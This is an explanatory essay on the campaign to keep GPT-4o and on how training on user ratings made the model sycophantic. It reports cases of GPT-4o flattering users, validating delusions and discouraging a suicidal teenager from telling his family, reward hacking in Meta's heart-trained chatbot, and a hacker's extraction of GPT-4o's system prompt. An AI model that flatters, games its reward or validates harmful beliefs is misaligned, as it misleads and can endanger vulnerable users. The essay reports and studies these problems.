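In Wu's study, about one in eight of the posts that made claims objected to how other people described GPT-4o's users. The #keep4o movement's press release called it insulting and dangerous to frame the support people got from the model as "addiction" or "delusion". The movement's own terms were "accessibility aid" and "cognitive bridge". Campaigners use "cognitive bridge" to mean a stable, predictable way of interacting that helps people, especially autistic people, process information and prepare for social situations. They wrote that they were "not replacing people" but using GPT-4o to engage with people better.

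Campaigners also collected stories to support this view. The 4o Resonance Library's *How many people has GPT-4o transformed?* presented 722 testimonials from people who said the model had changed their lives. It said this had happened "not through dependency". The archive had more than 1,300 testimonials by May 2026. Campaigners were looking for stories of transformation, so the archive cannot show how common such experiences were, or whether GPT-4o did its users more good than harm.

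Campaigners also argue that OpenAI encouraged people to bond with GPT-4o, then treated the bond as a mental health problem when it wanted to remove the model. When GPT-4o launched, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. Campaigners say the talk of illness drew attention away from broken promises and made complaints easier to dismiss. The campaign website Keep4o objected to "pathologizing language" for the same reason.

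Remarks by OpenAI staff made this worse. In November 2025 an employee known as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. According to the press release, another employee advertised a "4o funeral" on a San Francisco beach for the day of the model's retirement.

Whether people depended on GPT-4o in a harmful way is a question of evidence, and it is separate from whether OpenAI treated its customers fairly. A person can be unhealthily attached to a product and still be right that the company broke a promise about it.

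To show that removing GPT-4o would do serious harm, campaigners had to stress how much people relied on it, but this reliance also worried their critics. Campaigners responded by comparing the model to a prosthetic, arguing that someone who relies on an artificial leg would suffer badly without it, but nobody would call that an addiction.

Banks, who did not study Keep4o, gives a more practical reason to avoid dismissive labels. She told Syracuse University that people who lose an AI companion may grieve deeply without support if others do not recognise it as a real loss.

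## How had users' ratings already shaped GPT-4o?

The warmth that campaigners defended in August 2025 had come partly from users' ratings. For more than a year, OpenAI had recorded which of GPT-4o's answers people liked and used their reactions to train new versions of the model. The company had also set out to make ChatGPT friendlier.

### Updates that users "tend to prefer"

In its notes on the August 2024 update, which users tended to prefer, OpenAI also said that its staff kept adding good training data, removing bad data and trying new research methods, guided by user feedback and automated tests. The company therefore knew that people liked the changes before it could say what had changed.

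Later updates changed the model's style as well as its skills. In September OpenAI improved what GPT-4o saved to its memory of users, and in November it made the model's writing more natural and better suited to its audience. In January the model began using more emoji, which OpenAI thought might be most noticeable to people who used emoji themselves. By March 2025 OpenAI was calling the model more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative". It did not mention ratings in its notes on these updates.

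*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, gives a much fuller account of how ratings entered the training. In December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo telling them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and the article traces the history of that idea. The blogger Low (2025) reposted it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

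According to people involved in GPT-4o's training, OpenAI asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day and used their choices as a training signal. Staff called the approach LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One of them said that OpenAI first trained a language model "to copy the users" by predicting which answer they would pick. It then trained GPT-4o to "max out the score" by writing answers that this first model rated highly.

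OpenAI was already using these signals heavily before GPT-4o came out. The early versions trained this way hardly improved on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. OpenAI had entered GPT-4o there anonymously, and when it released the model in May 2024, GPT-4o topped the site's rankings with record scores.

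Staff also credited GPT-4o with increases in ChatGPT's daily users. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that this was "a 'wow' bump" rather than just a small, statistically significant one. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some colleagues had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

This account depends on unnamed insiders. A second Journal article, which the Greek outlet To Vima carried in February 2026, repeated the main points but drew on the same people. OpenAI has confirmed the general practice but not these details. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April 2025 update, that it taught its models using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

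### The update that won the tests

OpenAI came to care about how often people used its products. Turley told the New York Times that when his team hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023, some colleagues could not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

That month Turley was overseeing another update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed what happened from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions, each with a slightly different training recipe. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and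 were more likely to return to it daily.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had also changed how the model handled memory and given it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using these ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. If the Journal's account is right, however, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices between side-by-side responses since before its release, so the new signal added to the influence that users' approval already had.

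Before release, HH also had to pass the "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's second post-mortem, published on 2 May, gives a milder version of the warning. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts overlap, because the company also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. They differ on whether the specialists had identified the problem before OpenAI released HH. In the Times's version, they had,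 and their managers overruled them.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, though Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's other automated tests and the A/B results looked good, so it had to decide whether to hold back a popular model because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

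OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. Its release notes mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive, and Altman said on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Others competed to get the most ridiculous praise. To Vima reported that one user asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people who had ever lived. ChatGPT replied that he "might actually be closer to that than you realize".

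The behaviour also broke OpenAI's published Model Spec, which, as Fortune pointed out, already had rules against flattering users or agreeing with them all the time.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery while it prepared to remove the update. On Monday it started moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why did the tests miss it?

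People preferred HH in a test but then complained loudly about it, perhaps partly because people in the test were mostly judging single answers. A compliment can be pleasant once and irritating the tenth time, and it becomes even less convincing when other people post screenshots of the same one. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

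The complaints may also have come from a different group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the people who hated HH as OpenAI's most vocal users. OpenAI did not report in either post-mortem whether the average user's ratings fell after the release. Most people may still have liked HH, or barely noticed the change, when the company withdrew it.

The A/B test was also a poor check for flattery, because OpenAI had trained HH partly to win the same approval that the test measured.

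When staff examined what had gone into HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. An OpenAI employee responsible for model behaviour said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In its second post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that it believed its changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

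Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its system prompt, which included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". If the prompt was genuine, OpenAI's instructions encouraged the same behavior as GPT-4o's training. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

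OpenAI promised to change how it approved updates. It would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block it, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle changes. Users' approval would still count in training, but OpenAI said it would give much more weight to their long-term satisfaction.

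### How a change in weights can reverse the result

OpenAI's explanation is easier to follow with some arithmetic. If a company combines its reward signals by adding them up, the total reward for an answer is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the answer's score on one signal and each w is the weight the company gives that signal.

Suppose there are only two signals, a primary signal that rewards good advice and a second one based on user ratings. The model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. In this invented example, the primary signal scores the honest answer 0.4 higher, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the honest answer's lead is

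0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.4 − w

The honest answer wins as long as w is below 0.4. At 0.3 it leads by 0.1, and at 0.5 it trails by 0.1.

The same calculation shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. If one team moves 0.25 of the weight to thumbs ratings, the honest answer still leads by 0.15. If another team instead moves 0.2 to a different signal that favours flattery just as strongly, the honest answer leads by 0.2. Each change looks safe when tested alone, but together they move 0.45 of the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.05. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so nobody outside the company can check whether HH went wrong this way, but the example matches its account of changes that looked fine until it combined them.

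If the primary signal scores the honest answer higher by a and ratings score the flattering one higher by b, the flattering answer wins once the weight on ratings, w, exceeds a/(a + b). This threshold varies by question. When a user wants to stop taking prescribed medicine, the primary signal might favour honesty very strongly, so ratings would need a lot of weight to overcome it. When a user wants an opinion on a poem, it might favour honesty by only 0.1. If ratings still favour flattery by 0.6, a weight of about 0.14 is enough. As a company gives ratings more weight, flattery is therefore likely to appear first in conversations where it seems harmless and later in dangerous ones.

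### Do people actually prefer flattering answers?

The example assumes that ratings favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on data that Anthropic had used to train its assistants. Paid crowdworkers had compared pairs of answers and chosen the more helpful one. The researchers took 15,000 of these pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to find which features best predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

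Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since any single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, all else equal. The crowdworkers also rewarded truthfulness, so they were not simply choosing whatever pleased them.

A small preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose 55 people in 100 prefer the more agreeable of two answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the chatbot for giving the answer people are more likely to prefer. If no other training signal counteracts this, the chatbot can end up giving the agreeable answer almost every time, rather than the 55% of the time that would match people's preferences.

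Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against the preference model behind Claude 2, a 2023 assistant, increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. In another test, they generated several answers and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. This produced less truthful answers than the same procedure did when they told the preference model that the user wanted the truth.

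More recent work casts doubt on the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people like it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, argues that agreeing with someone is not sycophantic if they are right. The researchers used an AI grader to check whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of test cases.

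They applied it to three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries that its creators designed to capture diverse values. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

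The Chatbot Arena votes are nevertheless a warning for a company that uses the site as a guide. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, voters there favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two projects asked different people to judge in different ways. Chatbot Arena's visitors pick the answer they like. OpenAI's side-by-side comparisons in ChatGPT were much closer to that than to a careful study of values, so LUPO may have acquired the same bias towards agreeable answers. However, the published votes are not the ones OpenAI trained on, and nobody has published this analysis for ChatGPT's own data.

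The study also supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any further training. A model that has learned to agree a little too readily may therefore agree even more when it has access to stored details about the user.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

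Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI has described only in outline. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these reactions to train a version of Meta's Llama model, then tested it on real users.

Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a smaller model to predict whether an answer would get one. They chose hearts over thumbs because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since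 people who already liked the chatbot would both give more hearts and stay longer.

Next, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. Unlike in the worked example above, each objective had its own set of prompts, so the researchers did not add all three scores together for every answer. The weights still determined how strongly each objective influenced the model.

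| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users responded as the reward model had predicted. In the largest increase, the rate rose from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The result for the lower weight is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because one person may have sent many of the messages.

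Both versions received more hearts but scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight. People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals.

The most visible change was in the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which are close to the uses that many Keep4o campaigners valued most. Users tended to give hearts in that kind of conversation, although Han and colleagues had not asked the model to become a better companion.

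With the highest weight, the chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason, even when the user had only just said hello. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so farewells scored well and the model learned to produce them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

HH had nearly the opposite fault, pushing too hard to keep conversations going. The difference makes sense if each model learned from the habits of the people giving feedback. Meta rewarded a reaction that people often used to close a chat, while OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up and then chose the candidate that brought people back every day. The effect of "what users like" on a model's manner therefore depends largely on which button or habit the company counts.

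### Which GPT-4o did people defend?

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March known internally as GG. This removed the most extreme flattery, but GG had problems too. During the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that these updates included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

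OpenAI described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior", while To Vima reported that it remained sycophantic. Both can be true, because the restored model was less flattering than the version it replaced but, by Altman's account, still more flattering than he wanted.

GG, the March version, then stayed in place. OpenAI's release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it, an instruction added in May to help it use the image-generation tool. As far as those notes show, the March version was the model that people lost on 7 August. OpenAI had trained it on users' choices, and the company's chief executive had already called it sycophantic.

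Ratings cannot fully explain GG's manner, because the Model Behavior team had worked for years to turn ChatGPT from what the Times called "a prudent robot" into a warm, empathetic friend. Staff wanted some of the warmth, and users' choices may have strengthened it or pushed it further than staff intended. To separate the two influences, OpenAI would have to publish a comparison like Meta's, between versions of GPT-4o trained with and without user signals. The closest public evidence is the Journal's report that the early versions did much better with voters than on tests of ability.

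The campaigners were defending qualities that OpenAI had measured and rewarded, though they were not necessarily the people who had rated GPT-4o's answers. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and most never joined a protest. During Altman's question session on Reddit in August, one user told him to take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o "as a measure of success", as Schechner and colleagues reported. The user had a point by the standards of OpenAI's A/B tests, which had measured whether people liked the answers and came back the next day.

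## Was GPT-4o good or bad for the people attached to it?

Users liked GPT-4o and came back to it, but that does not show it was good for them. Some users credit it with saving their lives, while some families blame ChatGPT for a relative's death. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from individual cases, and the controlled studies tested something narrower than a long relationship with GPT-4o.

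### What users said they gained

Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025. According to To Vima, he also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said Jayce, the character she talked to, made her feel understood and more confident. Other users valued its help with work, or its predictable way of talking, which made a disability easier to live with.

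Some clinicians find such benefits plausible. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the psychologist Stephanie Johnson said that isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills, or to keep track of their thoughts as they might in a journal. Johnson was giving a professional opinion and had not measured whether GPT-4o helped people in these ways.

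Users are the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them. They have a harder time knowing what would have happened without GPT-4o, because people also recover from crises for other reasons, and another chatbot or a friend might have helped as much. Their accounts are still good evidence that some attached users felt much better for having the model.

Losing GPT-4o could also hurt people who relied on it, even if they would have been better off never starting to. Johnson compared the loss to losing a friend, since some users were losing a support system.

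### Did heavy use make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in late 2024 and published the results the following spring. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than three million conversations, analysed with automated classifiers, and 4,076 survey responses from users of ChatGPT's voice mode. About 1,700 of the responses came from unusually heavy users, who were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would distress them. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend.

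Emotional conversations were concentrated among a few people. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use, such as seeking support. Such signs were common in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all ChatGPT users therefore provides little information about the people most likely to join Keep4o.

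The same team also ran a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

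On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the time of year or something else could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

This pattern could have at least three causes. Long conversations may take time away from friends, lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, or something else, such as a breakup, may make people both lonelier and likely to use it more. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Phang and colleagues found that people with less social contact at the start later used ChatGPT more, which supports the second explanation, although the link was very weak (a correlation of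 −0.09). Adjusting for people's starting scores helps correct for differences that already existed, but not for later events such as a breakup in the second week.

The link between longer use and a drop in socialising was stronger, with a correlation of −0.217. Squaring that figure shows that differences in time spent account for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed. Fang and colleagues write that they cannot establish causation.

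The randomised parts of the study give little support to the idea that a warm manner is harmful in itself. For the same amount of use, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, and the engaging voice did no worse overall than the neutral one. But people talked to the engaging voice for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If warmth does harm by keeping people talking, a comparison at equal usage would not show that harm.

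The trial also involved few people like the campaigners. Participants used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Most had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers collected their data before OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which users lost that August.

### Crises and lawsuits

Some people used ChatGPT for many hours a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. It convinced an accountant in New York that he might be right to doubt reality, and told him that he lived in a computer simulation.

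One of those who died was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April 2025. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which attached users tend to have.

These reports are strong evidence that GPT-4o sometimes made a dangerous situation worse, but they cannot show how often. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says that most involved GPT-4o. That is partly to be expected even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for more than a year.

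In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some people belong to more than one group.

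The figures are uncertain because the signs are rare, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 500 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds another 300 people. OpenAI would report 700 cases, or 0.07%, but more than 40% would be mistakes. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

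More importantly, the estimates do not measure harm caused by GPT-4o. OpenAI made them after GPT-5 became the default, and people with psychosis or mania use ChatGPT for many reasons. To find out whether ChatGPT makes such episodes more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it.

OpenAI has more direct evidence about GPT-4o. It had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer to people who seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI picked cases that models were likely to get wrong, so the results don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use. The reviewers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the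 time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". Some campaigners replied that blaming the model for mental illness was a moral panic, like blaming video games for violence.

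In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. By February 2026, a judge had decided to combine 13 suits against the company.

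The litigation kept growing after OpenAI retired the model. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and say the products' sycophancy and imitated emotion make users dependent. Four people or families filed private suits the same day, one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. Many earlier private suits are now part of a single coordinated proceeding in California.

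Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped her stop taking the medicine that kept her alive. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had tested that claim. The woman died in 2026, so her case may not involve GPT-4o.

Trials could reveal chat logs and internal documents that researchers have never seen. But a court has to decide whether OpenAI is responsible for what happened to particular people, so even if every plaintiff won, the verdicts would not show how many other users GPT-4o had helped.

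### Had later models lost their empathy?

Many campaigners said that GPT-4o's successors were cold and had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations written by a clinical psychologist. The user wanted mental health support in eight of them and treated the chatbot as a companion in the other six. Each script had ten messages, which usually moved from describing a problem to asking for advice and then to signs of dependence or deeper distress.

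The researchers ran every script five times with each of three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, the small reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. They gave all three the same short instruction to be warm, helpful and honest about their limitations. An AI judge then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were equal.

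| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

The judge gave the three models almost the same score for empathy, which here meant recognising and validating the user's feelings. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis, while GPT-4o was less likely to give unsafe advice and more likely to refer people to a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, for example, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

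GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis at some points in a conversation than at others. In a scripted conversation with a 17-year-old who described self-harm, its crisis-detection score averaged 3.6 for the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Another script, about a lonely retired person who came to depend on daily chats, was closer to the situation of many attached users. GPT-4o's score in that script fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. Each script was run only five times, so these results are less certain than the overall averages.

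Keeman and Keeman suggest that people missed GPT-4o because it was less consistent. Users may remember a few unusually perceptive replies and forget the ordinary ones, so a model that is always good can seem mechanical. But GPT-4o's large variation was in how well it detected crises. Its empathy scores varied only a little more than GPT-5-mini's, with a standard deviation of 0.73 compared with 0.63. Empathy scores varied most for o4-mini, which inspired no comparable campaign. Keeman and Keeman explain that o4-mini was mainly for developers, but paying subscribers could also select it in ChatGPT. Their other suggestion, that users took GPT-4o's steady caution as a sign of care, fits the scores better, although they did not ask any users.

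The study is some evidence against the claim that newer models recognise and validate feelings less well, but it does not show that campaigners imagined the change. Many of them wanted to keep an established relationship, and someone who misses a companion called Hugh may find a new model equally sympathetic and still not recognise Hugh in it. One user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that every model could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". The scripted conversations could not test for that, because they all began without any shared history.

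The study also did not compare the two models most people had in mind. GPT-5-mini was not GPT-4o's main replacement in ChatGPT. The researchers probably tested an older version of GPT-4o than the one campaigners were defending, because they used the API, where the fixed versions all date from 2024. The first author's company makes the AI judge, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of clinicians. Average empathy scores were near 9 out of 10, which left little room to detect differences in warmth.

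### Why flattering advice is hard to judge

People may rate advice highly because it takes their side, so users' own ratings may not be a reliable alternative to an AI judge. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models sided with users. On questions about personal problems, the models were 48% more likely than people to approve of what the user had done or planned to do. They also sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

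The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions ran on GPT-4o, according to the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

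After the live chats, people who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants often called the supportive chatbot "objective" or "fair", so apparently many did not notice that it was taking their side.

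Rewriting the replies to sound like a close friend had no clear effect on how people judged the dispute, compared with the same advice in a neutral style. This suggests that a company could reduce flattery and keep much of the warmth that GPT-4o's users valued. However, testing a single reply cannot show what happens when someone talks to a warm chatbot every day for a year.

The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a critical one, and some of the difference may come from the critical one being too harsh. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live study, they could not know who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Still, the results show that people can prefer advice that makes them less likely to settle a conflict, and trust it more.

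### When is a preference good evidence of a person's interest?

People's stated preferences are good evidence of what is good for them when they can see the results that matter and compare them with an alternative. A novelist who has drafted chapters with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 can judge which drafts are more useful. An autistic user who finds one model's replies easier to follow knows this much better than OpenAI does. Many campaigners had used GPT-4o for months and had tried its successors, so on questions like these their opinion is better evidence than a quick thumbs-up rating.

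Users' preference for GPT-4o is weaker evidence that it was good for them if it affected the judgement they used to assess it. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend may blame the friend and remain grateful to the chatbot. If the chatbot encourages a person's delusion, they may value it most when it is doing the most harm. Longer experience does not solve this problem, because it can also deepen dependence. Regular use does not solve it either. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people returning to ChatGPT showed it was "useful enough to come back to", but participants in Cheng's experiments also said they would come back to the chatbot that flattered them.

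Campaigners reply that adults may judge this for themselves. OpenAI's staff disagreed over a similar question in 2020, when Replika's companions ran on the company's technology. Some considered this use too risky for vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted.

This reply does not assume that adults always know what is good for them, because people can have a right to make a bad choice. Evidence that flattery misleads them does not take that right away, but it does strengthen the case for telling them about the risk. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o after August 2025 had more warning than people who had been given it as the default, because by then OpenAI had publicly discussed its sycophancy and the danger to fragile users.

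The argument is much weaker for teenagers, who are at the centre of several lawsuits, and for people losing touch with reality. It also leaves out others who may be affected, such as the friend who never receives an apology. For well-informed adults who mainly risk harming themselves, the argument is a strong reason not to forbid them to use GPT-4o. But a right to use something does not oblige a company to keep supplying it, so campaigners also needed to show that OpenAI owed them continued access.

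## What did OpenAI change in later models?

After August 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to subscribers but focused on making newer models more likable. Turley had hinted at this when he said there might be other solutions if people were attached to GPT-4o's qualities and not to the model itself. Over the next fourteen months, the company changed ChatGPT's manner more than a dozen times. Some changes made it warmer, while others discouraged people from relying on it emotionally. One of the latter affected even subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o.

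The level at which OpenAI makes a change affects who notices it and how long it lasts. The company can withdraw a new system prompt the same day, but the effects of training can carry over into later models. A preset is supposed to affect only the people who select it, while the router can switch a user to a model they didn't choose. The table lists the main changes and the level of each, based on OpenAI's notes.

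| Date | Change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Four personality presets arrive with GPT-5 | Preset |
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer by default | Not stated |
| September 2025 | Some sensitive messages go to other models | Router |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to people in distress | Weights |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer by default; OpenAI revises the presets | New model, presets |
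| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 keeps GPT-5.1's tone | New model |
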